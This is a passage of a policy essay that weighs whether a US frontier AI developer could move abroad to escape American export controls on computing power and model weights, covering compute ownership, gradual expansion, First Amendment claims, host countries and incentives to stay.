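
Most of the evidence on computing power supports Redwood. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the largest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion this year. When Anthropic announced its largest purchase of computing power up to that point, it said the vast majority would be in the United States.

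Europe could not replace this capacity soon. In March 2026, Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* compared the roughly 57,000 AI chips in all of Europe's public supercomputers with the about one million at a single US campus that Amazon was building for Anthropic. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Leicht also expected a move to ruin Anthropic's plans to go public, because the company would have to win over investors again in a smaller market.

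Developers are expanding abroad, but slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* reported in April that Anthropic was hiring in London and Sydney, while OpenAI had paused its large projects in Britain and Norway. In August Anthropic rented 133 megawatts of capacity in Norway for six years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. That capacity is about 6 percent of the 2,200 megawatts planned for the campus Leicht describes.

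The location of a data centre matters less than who owns it and who made its chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what they had abroad. The table shows what the US government could do if Larkspur had already left, depending on where it rented computing power.

| Where Larkspur rents computing power | What the US government could do | What Larkspur could still use |
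|---|---|---|
| American company's data centre in Virginia | Order the owner to cut Larkspur off | Nothing |
| American company's data centre in Norway | Order the owner to cut Larkspur off, though Norway might object | Probably nothing |
| Norwegian company's data centre with Nvidia chips | Refuse the owner new chips unless it cuts Larkspur off | The existing chips, if the owner resists |
| Chinese company's data centre with Huawei chips | Very little | Everything |

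The last option would not keep a developer at the frontier for long. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Smuggling challenges Redwood's argument more than its comparison of batch sizes suggests. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Small shipments can evidently add up, but that took many buyers several years, and a departing developer would mostly need chips in American cloud companies' data centers.

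### Leaving gradually

A developer could spread its move over several years, opening an office in London, then a data centre in Norway, then a research group in Paris. None of these steps would look like a departure. Redwood expects even a gradual move to provoke the government, and cites a Biden-era requirement that companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the government has since rescinded that requirement, so a developer could now legally move more than half its computing power abroad.

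Leicht thinks allied countries could eventually host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power and business. He advises these countries to present this to Washington as an investment in US companies and to let Washington limit what technology moves. A developer that spread its operations this way would be less exposed to a single government's decisions but would still depend on the United States for most of its computing power.

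Gradual expansion weakens Redwood's argument about weights in particular. The essay says that moving them would be illegal, but as of December 2026 there is no general export control on model weights. The government would first have to issue an order, and copying the weights takes very little time. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry from Virginia to Dublin in about 27 minutes.

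A developer that serves European customers from European data centres may already have its weights there. In that case, an order could only restrict what the company did with them. Redwood's test for detecting theft, the appearance of a powerful model with no known origin, would not work either, because everyone would know where the model came from.

IEEPA may be less useful against weights than against money. A developer could argue that weights are protected "informational materials", as Legion LegalTech did about Fable, but would have a much harder time arguing that about a bank transfer.

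### Whether the government would act

Redwood's argument also assumes that a president would want to use these powers. Officials have since openly expressed that willingness. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in October 2026 that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model.

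But the administration lifted those controls after 18 days. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. It also notes that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then, so the government may have got what it wanted. The same administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China and suspended the 50 percent affiliates rule as part of a trade truce.

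Redwood anticipates the comparison with chips. Nvidia's profits from foreign sales stay in the United States, and the government can tighten chip controls again later, whereas a developer that has left is hard to bring back. These are good reasons to expect the government to respond more firmly to a departure than to chip sales. They apply less to a slow expansion abroad, from which American cloud companies and investors would also profit.

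The argument is convincing when applied to a developer that tries to move everything at once and stay at the frontier. It is weaker for one that moves gradually, and weakest for the model weights.

### Capabilities that spread without a move

Keeping a developer in the country may not keep its capabilities there. Graylin and Rosenwasser (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The day after the June letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government soon published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter,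 a service that connects users to many models, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026.

Z.ai must have trained its model well before the letter, so the letter could only have affected the timing and marketing. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, which depends on price as well as capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser also blame chip controls for pushing China to build cheaper models of its own. China narrowed the gap while the controls were in force, but its companies were also renting and smuggling American chips, so this is weak evidence about what strict controls would do.

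Their broader argument is harder to dismiss. If foreign models trail American ones by a few months, controlling a model's weights protects its capabilities for only about that long. Those months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. But a government should expect little more from keeping a developer's existing weights, and the stronger reason to keep the developer is the models it has not trained yet.

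### What a government can control after publication

A developer beyond the reach of US law, or a thief, could publish the developer's model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they are published, but that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints".

A government could restrict access to computing power, though this would limit some uses much more than others. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a 2-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size reduces that to seven. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A threshold like that can obstruct large training runs and services with millions of users, but a small group running a published model for its own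 use would stay far below it.

A government could also enforce rules against companies that host models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. A cloud company can watch for suspicious requests and close an account, but it cannot do anything about a model running on someone else's machines.

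Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and proposes banning open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article compares this objection to the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. The comparison is partly right, since a ban would keep a dangerous model off the large hosting services and make it less convenient to use. But copying a file costs almost nothing, whereas each gun has to be manufactured.

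### Rules without a comment period

Export officials can act faster than the Treasury could against inversions. A federal court struck down the Treasury's temporary rule on serial acquisitions because the department had skipped the public comment period. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, a section of the 2018 export control law, exempts most decisions made under that law from the public comment requirement and from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets people sue over arbitrary or unlawful agency action.

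Congress kept a few checks. The president must tell one committee in each chamber about proposed changes to the export regulations in advance and explain why they are needed. A company can also still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows. The second argument could matter a great deal, because the exemptions cover only what officials do under the export law and would not protect an order restricting the use of a hosted model if that use is not an export.

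Where Congress puts a relocation rule would therefore affect how quickly officials could change it. The anti-inversion clause in Senator Sanders's bill belongs to tax law, so the Treasury would normally have to take comments on its regulations. The Commerce Department could issue a similar definition of an American developer immediately, without taking comments. ATF's *Administrative procedures inapplicable* similarly excludes functions under the main arms export statute from the usual requirements for rulemaking and formal hearings.

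Acting quickly makes sense when the government is controlling something that a company can copy in half an hour, but it also leads to mistakes. If the Commerce Department had asked for comments before its June letter, it would have learned that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Officials could take comments on general criteria before an urgent case arises, then apply those criteria to a particular model without delay.

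### Whether weights are speech

A developer could also argue that an export control on model weights violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks, and an export licence is a form of permission. In a 2000 case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Michael cited past limits on encryption as a precedent for controlling AI, but a developer could use the same history to challenge the control.

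Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are similar to source code for First Amendment purposes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection, though it admits the point is contestable.

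Other First Amendment arguments extend beyond the weights. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that the First Amendment may bear on weights and outputs to some extent, but argues that safety laws can survive a First Amendment challenge.

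A developer's First Amendment claim would be stronger if it published the weights than if it sent them secretly to its own parent company. A developer that publishes a model can say that researchers will learn from it, while a confidential transfer from San Francisco to Dublin looks more like moving equipment. Leaving the country might also weaken the claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Larkspur's US subsidiary and American users would keep theirs.

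Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing systems to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Export law does not routinely provide either, so the exemptions that let officials act quickly could become a weakness if courts decide that weights are speech.

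### The country that takes the developer in

Courts in many countries have traditionally refused to collect another government's taxes. The IRS could usually collect from inverted companies without those courts' help, because the companies had property in the United States. To stop an Irish company from training or publishing a model in Ireland, the US government would need either Irish cooperation or enough economic pressure to replace it.

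Some governments would like to host an American developer. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department's letter, Austria proposed that the European Union consider hosting Anthropic. Austria's state secretary for digitalization called for exploring the company's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU, in a letter quoted in Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He conceded that people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

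Britain had made a more modest attempt that spring. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that officials drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock listing there. PYMNTS reports that a person familiar with the talks called the listing aspirational and unlikely.

Anthropic has shown no public interest in leaving. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that the company's representative told a European Parliament committee it would continue to cooperate with the US government. Leicht had warned that public offers of this kind would force the company to prove its loyalty and give it no extra leverage, since Washington knew it could not leave.

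If a developer moved to an allied country, Redwood expects the United States to apply pressure there too. It could prosecute the company's leaders and deny the company specific American services, which would cause less diplomatic damage than sanctions on the host country. Redwood cites US sanctions on Iran as one precedent. European governments opposed those sanctions, and the EU forbade its companies to comply with some of them, but many companies followed the sanctions anyway to protect their American business. A government that had just acquired a leading AI developer might resist harder because it would have more to lose.

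The host country might also have strict rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report incidents, and has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026. China requires a security assessment before any public release, and developers had completed the required filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. A developer that left the United States to avoid safety rules would therefore have fewer attractive destinations than a company looking for a low tax rate. But these rules mostly govern how a company releases a model to the public, and would not necessarily stop it from sending the weights to a third country.

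A host country that adopted a matching control on model weights could enforce it far better than the United States could from abroad, because its inspectors could enter the data centre and its courts could order the operator to turn off the power. In return, the United States could let developers send weights there without a licence, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for 18 allies and partners.

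### Giving developers less reason to leave

The 2017 tax law reduced the gain from inverting by cutting the corporate rate. For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be lighter controls at home or similar controls in every country they might move to.

The government could ease some of the burden on developers without any loss of security by publishing its criteria, deciding on licences quickly and providing a reliable way to clear foreign employees. Clearance is especially important. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading developers, so a ban on access by foreigners can shut a company's own engineers out of its best models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the 18-day shutdown in June helped Chinese competitors and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch American models off. Officials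 would do less of this damage if they used the control more predictably.

The government could also compensate developers for some of what a control costs them. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve research that found chip controls reduced US companies' market value by more than $150 billion, and argue that companies invest less in research when they can sell to fewer customers. Their proposed tax credits would offset that loss while leaving the control in place. A credit would do little to keep founders who want to leave because they distrust the government.

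Matching controls abroad would work like the international minimum tax on large multinationals. If Britain, Canada and the EU restricted model weights in the same way as the United States, a developer could not avoid the restrictions by moving among them. The minimum tax's exemption for American businesses shows how such agreements can weaken.

Lowering the standard itself is riskier than lowering a tax rate. If companies respond to a tax cut by reporting more profit at home, the extra profit can offset part of the lost revenue. A 21 percent tax on $100 million of profit raises $21 million, the same as a 35 percent tax on $60 million. If the government gets the rate wrong, it can raise it again the next year. But having more developers at home does not compensate for one dangerous model whose weights get out because the rules were too loose. The government could tighten the rules afterwards,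 but the model would still be in circulation, including in countries that had kept their rules strict.
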